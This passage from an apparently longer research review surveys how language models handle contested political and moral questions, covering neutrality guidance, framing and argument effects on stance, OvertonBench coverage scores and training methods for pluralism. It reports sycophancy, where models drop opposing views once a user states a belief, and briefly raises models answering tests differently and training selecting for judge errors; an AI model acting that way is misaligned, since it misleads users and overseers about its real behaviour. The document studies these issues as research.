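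OpenAI's guidance is meant to prevent this mistake. It separates questions of fact from moral questions and warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. This distinction is harder to apply when a question is both factual and moral. The death penalty debate, for example, includes the empirical question of whether executions deter murder. A model that writes "supporters say that it deters crime, while opponents say that it does not" presents that empirical question as a matter of opinion.

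A contributor to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argues that vague both-sides answers are inadequate when the stakes are high, and proposes that models identify empirical claims and value judgments separately. An answer on the death penalty could report the evidence on deterrence once for all readers, then explain what follows for someone who cares most about retribution, preventing murders or avoiding wrongful executions. This is better than assigning every claim to a side, though some disagreement about facts will remain because the evidence is sometimes inconclusive.

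An instruction to give both sides can also lead a model to leave out a third. On the street question, a model that follows the instruction literally would probably contrast broad expansion with present access and omit expansion with exemptions. Its coverage would rise from one third to two thirds, but it would miss the view held by 30% of residents, three times as many as support present access. Compromises are especially likely to be left out because a debate format presents the ends of a scale.

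One response to this objection is to ask for all the main positions instead of both sides. OpenAI's guidance refers to "significant views" and Anthropic's to multiple perspectives, so the objection applies more to Meta's wording. But OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives only a case for and a case against. Anthropic's test pairs two opposing positions, so it doesn't penalize a model for never mentioning a third. In OvertonBench's results, neutrality and coverage are negatively correlated, which is a reason to score them separately.

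### Who decides what is contested

Any such instruction requires deciding which questions it applies to. Anthropic's criterion is a lack of consensus, but experts may agree on a question that still divides the public, and people in different countries may regard different moral questions as closed. OpenAI lists slavery and genocide as questions with a clear moral answer, but few people would object to those examples, so they provide limited guidance. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of many of the new examples in the 2026 text, saying their answers are too obvious to teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

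The boundary also moves over time. Hall points out that people may later stop accepting what they now regard as fact. Developers still have to draw a line somewhere, so that a model neither gives false balance on settled questions nor imposes its own answers on contested ones. They can publish where they draw it and why, so that others can object. For a question near the line, a model could explain which part is settled and which part people still dispute.

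Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible but that AI developers can approximate it. Even a careful survey of views involves choosing which views to include, what to call them, which to put first and how much space to give each. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" both have political associations, and a longer substitute may sound evasive. Declining to take a side can also favour one. Hall warns that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo, which favours people who want to keep a law over those who want to change it.

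Neutrality can still be a useful aim. A developer can check that opposing requests get equally thorough help, that the order of views varies, and that people on each side recognise their position in the model's description of it. These checks can show that one model is less slanted than another, but they don't prove that either is neutral.

Hall also considers having companies offer different models for different political outlooks. Answers would then vary between models, and no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But users would probably choose the model that already agreed with them, so each person might see even less disagreement than before.

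### Stance shifts from the question itself

Many features of a prompt besides a neutrality instruction change which side a model takes, so comparing answers with and without the instruction may not be enough to test it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of several of these features with a set of questions called POLI-SHIFT. They tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten topics from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

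To test wording, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". To test premises, they used questions with opposing assumptions, for example that immigration strains public services or that it contributes to economic growth. To test the effect of the user's identity, they added a description of the person asking to the same question. They placed every answer on a five-point scale. The table shows the gap between the average answers to prompts that leaned one way and prompts that leaned the other.

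| What changed | Format of the answer | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | Multiple choice | 0.51 to 1.55 points | 0.16 to 1.01 points |
| Contested terms | Written | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Premises | Multiple choice | 0.37 to 1.26 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| Premises | Written | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.70 to 1.79 |
| User's stated ideology | Multiple choice | 0.83 to 1.48 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

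The answers moved towards the side the prompt suggested. Changing only the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Reversals were less common in written answers, at 9.8% and 1.2%, though the open-weight figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the stance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed its multiple-choice answers in 20.9% of pairs, so a recent closed model can still be very sensitive to wording.

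The effect of premises is the hardest to interpret. A person can consistently agree that immigration strains some services and that it helps the economy grow, so a model that accepts both premises has not necessarily changed its position on immigration policy. The effect of contested terms is easier to interpret, although such terms are rarely exact synonyms.

The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect on the answers, but stated ideology had a large effect. Users who said they were liberal got more liberal answers, and those who said they were conservative got more conservative ones. OpenAI's current guidance appears to rule out this kind of adjustment, since a person who mentions being conservative has not asked for a conservative answer. As with answers in different languages, the answers vary more between users, but no individual user sees more views.

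### Supplied arguments and artificial prompts

Arguments in the prompt can change a model's stance even when the question is neutral. In the MillStone experiments, Triedman and Shmatikov gave models arguments by human writers on 107 disputed issues. Each prompt contained arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. The models changed their stance significantly on many issues, and Grok 3 was the most responsive. Some shifts went against the arguments, as when one-sided arguments against a ban on TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favourable to the ban.

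Supplying arguments also changed how often models took a side. Without any arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time and on the legalisation of abortion 37.8% of the time. Adding arguments, even balanced ones, greatly reduced its refusals. A developer who adds arguments for both sides to the prompt to get balanced answers may therefore get more answers that take a side.

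*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) used 30 polemic questions and lists of simple one-sentence arguments. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b originally answered "yes" to 13% of the questions, but to 60% when given a single paragraph of arguments for "yes". Most of that increase disappeared when the paragraph contained arguments from a different question, so the content of the arguments mattered, not just the presence of one-sided text.

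When the prompt instead presented the arguments as a conversation in which the model had already accepted each one, "yes" answers rose only to 17%. Neutral answers rose from 57% to 77%, mainly because the model stopped answering "no". One-sided arguments against a model's usual answer can therefore make the model look more neutral. Someone who counted only neutral answers could mistake this for the effect of a neutrality instruction.

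Even a question that looks neutral can distort measurements of a model's political leaning. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts made by inserting topics into fixed templates with more natural prompts that a model wrote from real examples. The same model appeared to have different political leanings depending on the kind of prompt. The difference was clearest when the prompts were meant to be neutral, where the templates made the leaning look stronger.

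People ranked the templated prompts as less realistic than both real prompts and model-written ones, and other language models distinguished the templated prompts even more sharply. A model that recognises a test might answer differently than it would to a user, though Chalkidis did not test whether that happens. Developers should therefore check that a neutrality instruction that works on templates also works on realistic questions before relying on it.

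### A fair before-and-after comparison

A fair comparison must use the same questions, premises, user descriptions, supplied documents, language and answer format with and without the instruction. Translation can reverse a model's stance, and the multiple-choice and written answers of the open-weight models in POLI-SHIFT fell on the same side of the scale in only 70.6% of matched cases.

It is better to test opposing wordings under both conditions, because the instruction may work for one wording and fail for another. Keeping a single wording is safe but would not reveal this. The invented scores below, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), illustrate the problem.

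| | Wording that suggests support | Wording that suggests opposition | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| With the instruction | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Here the instruction moves the average answer half a point closer to the middle of the scale and makes the answers depend less on the question's wording. Someone who compared the opposing wording without the instruction (3.2) to the supportive wording with it (3.4) would wrongly conclude that the instruction had raised support. This mistake is easy to make because people writing a "neutral" prompt often replace the loaded terms at the same time. In POLI-SHIFT, contested terms alone moved answers about gun control by an average of 1.01 points, twice the invented shift in the table.

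An average score near the middle, such as 3, may come from thorough surveys of the main positions, vague paragraphs about complexity, or equal numbers of committed answers on each side. Evaluators therefore need to count the positions in each reply and count refusals separately for each side. In POLI-SHIFT, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with user descriptions, and it failed to answer more often when the described user was conservative. An average over the remaining answers would not show that difference.

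## Covering many views in one answer: OvertonBench and training for coverage

The work in this section aims at Overton pluralism, where one reply sets out the range of reasonable views, so repeated replies do not have to differ. Measuring this requires a list of the positions people hold and a way to tell whether a reply contains each one. OvertonBench gets both from members of the public, who write down their views and judge whether a model's answer represents them. Other researchers have built systems, or trained single models, to include more views in one answer.

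### How OvertonBench finds the views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States whose mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party matched the population's. Fifteen of the 60 questions were political ones from the study of perceived slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The other 45 came from PRISM, a collection of questions that people in many countries had put to chatbots, such as whether piracy is theft. Each participant took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For each question, the participant:

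1. wrote a short statement of their own view
2. rated answers from eight models on how well each represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully)
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by others.

A clustering program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one view. This avoids the trouble that embeddings have with stance, because votes record which statements people accept. Participants approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups reflect real differences in opinion, but many overlap.

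An answer covers a view if the group's average rating is at least 4. For each question,

coverage = number of views the answer covers ÷ number of views in the sample

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version instead adds the shares of participants who hold the covered views.

One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The votes produced six views, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. About 61% of participants held the first, which favored stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% held the second, which accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. The model's unweighted coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its coverage weighted by the share of participants holding each view is 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six views.

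Seven models are unlikely to have all failed to mention stricter gun laws, so a rating of 4 must require more than a mention. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured mention and emphasis separately in clinical cases. Models scored 0.86 for mentioning the relevant values, but only 0.62 on a measure of how much they emphasised the values that physicians favoured.

The threshold is also stricter than the paper's formal definition, which requires only that most holders of a view feel represented. If four members of a group rate an answer 4 and the fifth rates it 1, the average is 3.4 and the view counts as missing.

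### Scores and one-person views

The average score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.39. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score (0.42) and Google's Gemma 3 27B the lowest (0.35). Only Gemma differed significantly from the average, so the order of the others means little. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687. The models therefore leave out partly different views, but nearly a third of the views appear in none of their answers.

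The average weighted score was 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and DeepSeek V3 was the only model to score higher, at 0.530.

The models' ranking depended heavily on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 lowest (0.219). On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 scored highest (0.492) and o4-mini was significantly below average. An earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 questions, had ranked o4-mini first.

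Two answers with the same unweighted coverage can serve very different numbers of people. On climate policy, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each covered one of four views. About 80% of participants held the pro-regulation view that o4-mini covered, and 5% held the view that Llama covered, which put more weight on the economy.

Some views were also held by only one person. The political questions produced between 3 and 19 views each, from about 60 participants. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight views, but only 7% of participants held those four, or about one person per view. About four people's ratings of one answer thus determined half of the possible score on that question. Llama 4 Maverick also covered four views, which 86% of participants held.

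Giving every view equal weight is meant to protect minorities, but a group of one person is weak evidence that a minority view exists. That person may have voted carelessly or combined common opinions in an unusual way. Setting a minimum group size would remove many of these cases. Reporting the weighted score alongside the unweighted one, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues do, at least makes them visible.

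A single readable answer can't realistically get a perfect score when there are 19 views to cover. A better target might be the score of a well-informed person's answer written under the same conditions, but OvertonBench has no such comparison. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Majer and colleagues, 2026), a study of book reviews, does compare models' output with human samples of equal size.

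### The automated judge and newer models

The eight models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, and surveying people again for each new model is expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate an answer. The prompt contained the participant's written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question.

They used this judge to score three models from the second half of 2025 on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, both slightly below o4-mini's 0.362 in the same analysis. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of the eleven models, so the judge does not seem to have been biased towards its own model family. All three developers have since released newer models.

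Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and people's, where 1 would mean the same order. This figure overstates how well the judge matches people, because they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of each ranking was bound to match. The correlation between all eight predicted scores and the human scores is only about 0.26. It is about 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked second to last.

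The judge's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the same person's ratings of the other answers gave an error of 0.70, so the judge was only slightly more accurate. Developers can use its scores to choose which models to test with people, but the scores are too rough to establish that GPT-5.1 covers fewer views than Grok 4.

### Coverage and neutrality

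The study of perceived slant also tested seven of the models. On the 15 questions shared by both studies, models with higher coverage tended to be perceived as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes several views may seem biased by comparison.

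That is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish it. Even if coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear in more than a third of such samples. The correlation probably depends most on o4-mini, which had the highest coverage on these questions and the second-strongest slant of all the models in the slant study. On gun control and climate policy, it satisfied the large group that favoured regulation. It may have done so by leaning towards regulation, which would raise its coverage but also make its answers look slanted to the left.

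A larger study of newer models found that one answer can include both sides and seem fair to both. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted 200 prompts on 20 American policy issues from Reddit posts. Some prompts were neutral and others were strongly worded. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided answers and balanced answers. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants stated their position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing where it came from. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

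| Answer | Participants on the conservative side | Participants on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The first and fourth rows compare the same model on the same questions, with only the instruction changed. The companies' own bias tests lack this comparison. Approval rose by 0.08 on the conservative side and fell by 0.03 on the liberal side. The balanced answers were also short and had a fixed structure, which may account for part of the change.

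Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by its approval from each side. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind won on more than three.

Participants also rated whether the answer was biased and whether it included their own view. Both ratings were strongly correlated with approval, which is hard to explain if neutrality and coverage generally conflict. But the study considered only two sides of each issue, so an answer could get equal approval from both sides while leaving out a third position, such as expansion with exemptions on the street question. The conflict that Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe would most likely appear with such intermediate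 or minority views.

Including the other side usually lowered approval only slightly. On average, people's approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that argued only their own side, but among conservatives on abortion, the drop was 26%. Some participants objected to the other side appearing at all, and one wrote that school vouchers do not have two sides.

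Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer adds views, even if the additions make the answer harder to read or lose another group's approval. This is true of the formula, but participants rated whole answers, so someone whose view got one line in a long list might well have given a low rating. The benchmark can therefore reflect some of the harm from adding views, but it doesn't measure readability or approval directly.

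### Validity and the user's own opinion

Coverage alone rewards a model for listing as many views as it can. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity. If H is the set of views that people hold or can defend and M is the set of views in the model's output, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|

The bars mean "the number of views in", and M ∩ H is the set of views in both M and H. Both figures depend on someone deciding which views match, and on removing duplicates first so that three wordings of one view don't count as three views.

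OvertonBench measures only coverage. Participants judge whether an answer includes their own view, but nobody checks whether it also includes views that no one holds. An answer could add several invented positions without losing points, as long as they did not displace real ones.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which takes its views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. A program breaks the comments into single opinions and groups similar ones. A language model then checks whether an answer expresses each group's opinion. Researchers can then calculate coverage and a form of validity without running a new survey.

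The main finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes, because the model leaves out opposing views. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. Stating the user's belief in the prompt also reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions about a personal dispute, from 77.4% to 71.2%.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on benchmark scores, since people often reveal an opinion in how they ask. A model could score well on OvertonBench's mostly neutral questions and still give one-sided answers to users who have already taken a side, who may have the most to gain from seeing other views. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues for this reason that answers must keep disagreement visible after a user expresses a view. The effects of stated ideology in POLI-SHIFT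 also support this concern.

According to the published peer reviews and replies for PluralEval, the judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs, and most of its errors came from accepting an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. These errors probably make coverage look too high in general, but they would not easily explain a drop in coverage when the user states a belief. One reviewer objected that the researchers pooled the views from several answers, whereas a user normally reads one. Another noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe the results as specific to Reddit.

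### Combining community models

Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to build a system for coverage. It uses several small models, each trained on text from a different community, rather than relying on one model to produce every view. Each small model responds to the question, and a larger model combines the responses into a single answer.

The design makes it easy to see where a view came from and to add a missing community. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that no later weighting can restore a perspective that none of the components supplies. Equal weights also make the result depend on how the developer divides the communities. If one community model represents drivers and another represents cyclists, each contributes half of the material. If the developer splits the drivers into commuters and delivery workers, drivers contribute two thirds.

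The original evaluation used a program to detect values from a fixed list, and had people or GPT-4 choose the more pluralistic of two answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that neither test measures how much of the range of human views an answer covers. Combining communities also does not ensure that the system reproduces how opinion divides. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tested this approach on survey questions where no option had more than 60% support, and found that both it and asking a model directly put too much probability on one option.

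### Rewarding coverage in training

Running several models for every question is slow. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained single models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to give many views without being prompted to. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

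The reference views came from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations, each with relevant values, rights and duties that a language model wrote and people reviewed. About half of the 31,028 situations contained at least one view that repeated another. Fu and colleagues flagged pairs of views with similar embeddings and had the model Qwen3-14B judge three times whether each pair had the same meaning. If it judged that they did at least twice, they deleted one of the pair. They discarded situations with only one or two views left. For those with three or four, Qwen3-14B wrote new views and people checked them. This left 30,781 situations with at least five views each.

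Qwen3-14B also wrote about 16,000 example answers. The smaller models first imitated these to learn a two-part format, with a list of named perspectives followed by a readable summary. The reinforcement learning then used 12,000 situations and the reward

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format score

Coverage is the share of reference views that the listed perspectives match. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed. The format score is at most 0.2 and falls to 0 if the list contains near-duplicates. In practice, the first two terms rise in steps up to their maximum, but the formula shows their relative importance. If an answer lists six perspectives, two of which duplicate each other, its uniqueness is 5/6. If it also matches three of five reference views, its reward is 0.9 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.15.

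For each situation, the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The program finds matches with an embedding model that Fu and colleagues trained for this purpose. Simple matching, which links each perspective to the most similar reference view, can count the same point twice. Suppose the reference views on car-free streets concern safety and shop takings, and an answer says that car-free streets prevent crashes and make walking safer. These two statements might have similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 with the safety view, and 0.30 and 0.25 with the shop view. With a threshold of 0.7, simple matching would accept both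 statements.

Fu and colleagues instead pair a statement with a view only if each is the other's best match and their similarity is above the threshold. They then remove both and look for the next pair. Here the first statement is paired with the safety view. Only the view about shops is left for the second statement, and their similarity of 0.25 is below the threshold, so coverage is one half. The program also masks words from the question, since these make unrelated views look alike. Without the stricter matching, one trained model's average score on situations with five reference views was 39.4 instead of 54.6.

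### What the trained models gained

The table compares the trained models with models explicitly instructed to present many views. The middle column shows how strongly, on average, the answers implied the reference views in situations that Fu and colleagues had set aside for testing. The last column gives scores on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores are not comparable with those from the human study.

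| System | Match with reference views (0 to 100) | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructed | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructed | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training more than doubled Llama's match with the reference views but raised its OvertonBench score by only 0.03. The trained Qwen3-8B clearly beat GPT-5.4 on the reference views but scored slightly below it on OvertonBench. Much of the gain on the reference views therefore probably comes from learning which kinds of views ValuePrism contains and how they are worded. The smaller gain on OvertonBench is better evidence that the models learned something general, because the questions and the source of the views were different.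 Both trained models also scored higher on OvertonBench than the same models with an explicit instruction, so training can add something that a prompt does not.

Without the uniqueness term, answers kept growing after the first 20 training steps, because a longer list has more chances to match a reference view. Adding the term stabilized their length without lowering coverage. When Fu and colleagues gave uniqueness as much weight as coverage, nearly all the listed views were distinct, but the average match on situations with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7. Length does not explain the trained models' advantage over instructed models with no length limit, because the instructed models wrote considerably longer answers.

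The reward includes uniqueness but not validity, so it does not penalize distinct views that match nothing in the reference set. A model that lists 20 different perspectives and matches all five reference views gets full marks for coverage and uniqueness, although its validity by the formula above is only 0.25. Some of the other 15 might be good arguments that the reference set lacks, and others might be views that nobody holds, but the reward is the same either way. Adding validity to the reward would discourage invented views, but it would also penalize real ones that are missing from the reference set.

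Every score in the table also comes from a program or a language model. Fu and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the models just learned to exploit one judge's mistakes. But automated judges can share mistakes, and the doubts about predicting people's ratings also apply to the OvertonBench scores. In the original study, the automated judge rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers much higher than people did. A developer who trained many versions of a model and kept the one with the highest predicted score would tend to select for this kind of error. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using their judge only to shortlist models, then testing those models on people. For trained models, that would mean asking people who hold each view whether the answer represents them.

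### Who sets the range of views

The quality of the list of views limits how well a model trained or tested on it can represent what people think. OvertonBench draws its list from about 60 US residents per question. For Fu and colleagues' training data, a language model wrote the views and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these views may favour the values of majority groups. Their paper calls them "human" reference views, which overstates how directly they reflect what people think.

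OvertonBench also depends partly on machine-written text. The first participants had no statements by others to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. For the PRISM questions, a language model wrote eight statements per question in the style of real participants. Later participants could vote on statements written by people, but the supplied statements may have influenced which groups the program found.

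Limiting the sample to one country matters most on topics such as gun ownership, where the range of acceptable opinion differs between countries. The PRISM questions came from people around the world, but only Americans supplied the answers. Wu and Bodhwani searched for work up to October 2026 and found no study of Overton pluralism that compared countries or examined the range of views within a subgroup. A high OvertonScore is therefore no evidence that a model covers the main views in India or Brazil.

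Covering many views also requires a rule for deciding which are too rare to include. Stray and colleagues suggest one from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k views and the population has n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people is guaranteed a place. With room for three views on car-free streets, a group would need a third of residents to be guaranteed a place, and only broad expansion has that much support. With room for four, the threshold falls to 25%, and expansion with exemptions is guaranteed a place too. The 10% who want to keep the present access would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for ten views. Because the guarantee is proportional, six of those ten places could go to variants of broad expansion.

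The rule makes the trade-off between length and inclusion explicit, and it would exclude OvertonBench's one-person views from any answer of normal length. But it selects views by how many people hold them, regardless of evidence, so a refuted claim with enough believers would qualify. Stray and colleagues accept this for questions of value, arguing that excluding a large faction is more dangerous than repeating its ideas, though they make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence. For partly factual questions, a developer would have to check the evidence for each view as well as how many people hold it.

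## Training models so that repeated answers vary

Training for distributional pluralism aims for a range of views across repeated replies, rather than within a single reply as in training for coverage. To achieve this, researchers have changed the answers that raters compare, the training objective, and the text that the model learns to imitate.

### Where post-training loses variety

In the Olmo 3 experiments, averaged over 15 tasks, the version that imitated two other models lost most of its variety during the imitation stage, while the version with broader data lost it in two steps. Karouzos and colleagues found larger losses on the PRISM questions, where the first version ended with 78% less variety in meaning than the base model, compared with 62% on average. It lost 79% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where fewer different answers may be an improvement.

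A contradiction classifier gave more mixed results. The first version's PRISM answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, even though their embeddings had converged. The second version's answers no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining contradictions came from different stances or from incoherence.

Training on broader data can also restore some variety. The second version began as a copy of the first, made after the first had been trained to imitate the two other models. Further imitation training on answers from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the variety that copy had lost. The last stage, reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, changed variety little on average. It added 4 percentage points of the base model's variety in one version and removed 5 in the other.

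Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone, because the first version's answers stayed just as uniform when it skipped its step-by-step reasoning. That result rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but it is weak evidence about other prompts, some of which do recover variety. The experiments better support the narrower conclusion that the diversity of the training data strongly affects how much variety a model loses and when.

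### Showing raters answers that differ

In preference training, people usually choose between answers that a model has written. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and the model produces four secular replies. A rater who would have preferred a religious reply can only pick the best-worded secular one. The data then show which wording raters prefer but not whether they prefer religious or secular consolation, no matter how many raters are religious.

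Sampling more answers from the same model is an inefficient remedy. If the model gives a religious reply 4% of the time, a set of four independent samples has a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one. The other 85% of sets contain no religious replies, so they provide no information about a preference for them.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers selected three of the answers to express opposite values and a balance between them. The fourth was a model's default answer, which they left out of the main analysis.

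Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions on which values differ around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. People's choices in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions. English answers from 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression sides, in a range that included only 41% of people's scores.

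The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because people chose among answers selected to be far apart, while the models wrote freely. Each person also answered only about 14 requests on these dimensions, so chance accounts for part of the spread between people. The test of candidate sets is more direct. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

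The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this by asking for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%, although they had not asked for either kind by name.

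They then tested whether training could use the difference. They took requests from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always preferred one value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on ordinary candidates barely moved two Llama models towards the chosen value, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. The trained models won about half of their comparisons with the originals, as they would by chance. After training on negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70% to 90%.

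GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results, and it agreed with hand labels on only 78% to 86% of test pairs. But it scored all the candidate sets, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them.

The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people gave judgments, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single request. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

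Human raters provide a check on validity that most prompting methods lack. The model may still write a caricature of a traditional answer, but researchers can see from the data whether people with traditional values ever choose it.

Community Alignment does not make a model's repeated answers vary. The training experiments moved each model towards one value at a time, and a model that always gives a traditional answer is as uniform as one that always gives a secular answer. Training on everyone's pooled choices would still favour the majority's answer unless the developer also changed the training objective.

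### Giving entropy its own weight

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the researchers point out that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, meaning the model as it was before preference training, does two jobs with one setting. It rewards varied answers, and it rewards answers that the reference model would be likely to write. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each job its own weight:

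objective = expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model

Cross-entropy is low when the model writes answers to which the reference model gives a high probability. Standard training is the special case in which α equals β. The distribution that maximises the objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

A small α magnifies every difference in reward. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, standard training with α and β at 0.1 raises the 80/20 ratio to the tenth power, so the minority's answer appears about once in a million replies. This sharpening comes from disagreement between raters, so it would occur even without typicality bias.

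The street question shows what a larger α does. Suppose the reference model gives broad expansion a probability of 0.7, expansion with exemptions 0.2 and present access 0.1, while the raters divide 60/30/10 among the same three answers. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the rewards are the natural logarithms of the raters' shares, or −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. With β fixed at 0.1, the formula gives the following shares of answers.

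| α | α/β | Broad expansion | With exemptions | Present access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 1 | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 82.4% | 16.0% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 63.4% | 27.9% | 8.7% |

When α is 1, the answers come close to the raters' split. The remaining difference comes from the reference model's probabilities, which still have a slight effect.

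The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens, and it keeps the answers in the same order. Slocum and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on general chat preferences and paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. The method gave a better trade-off than higher temperatures on all nine pairings, and a better trade-off than top-p, min-p and similar cut-offs on six.

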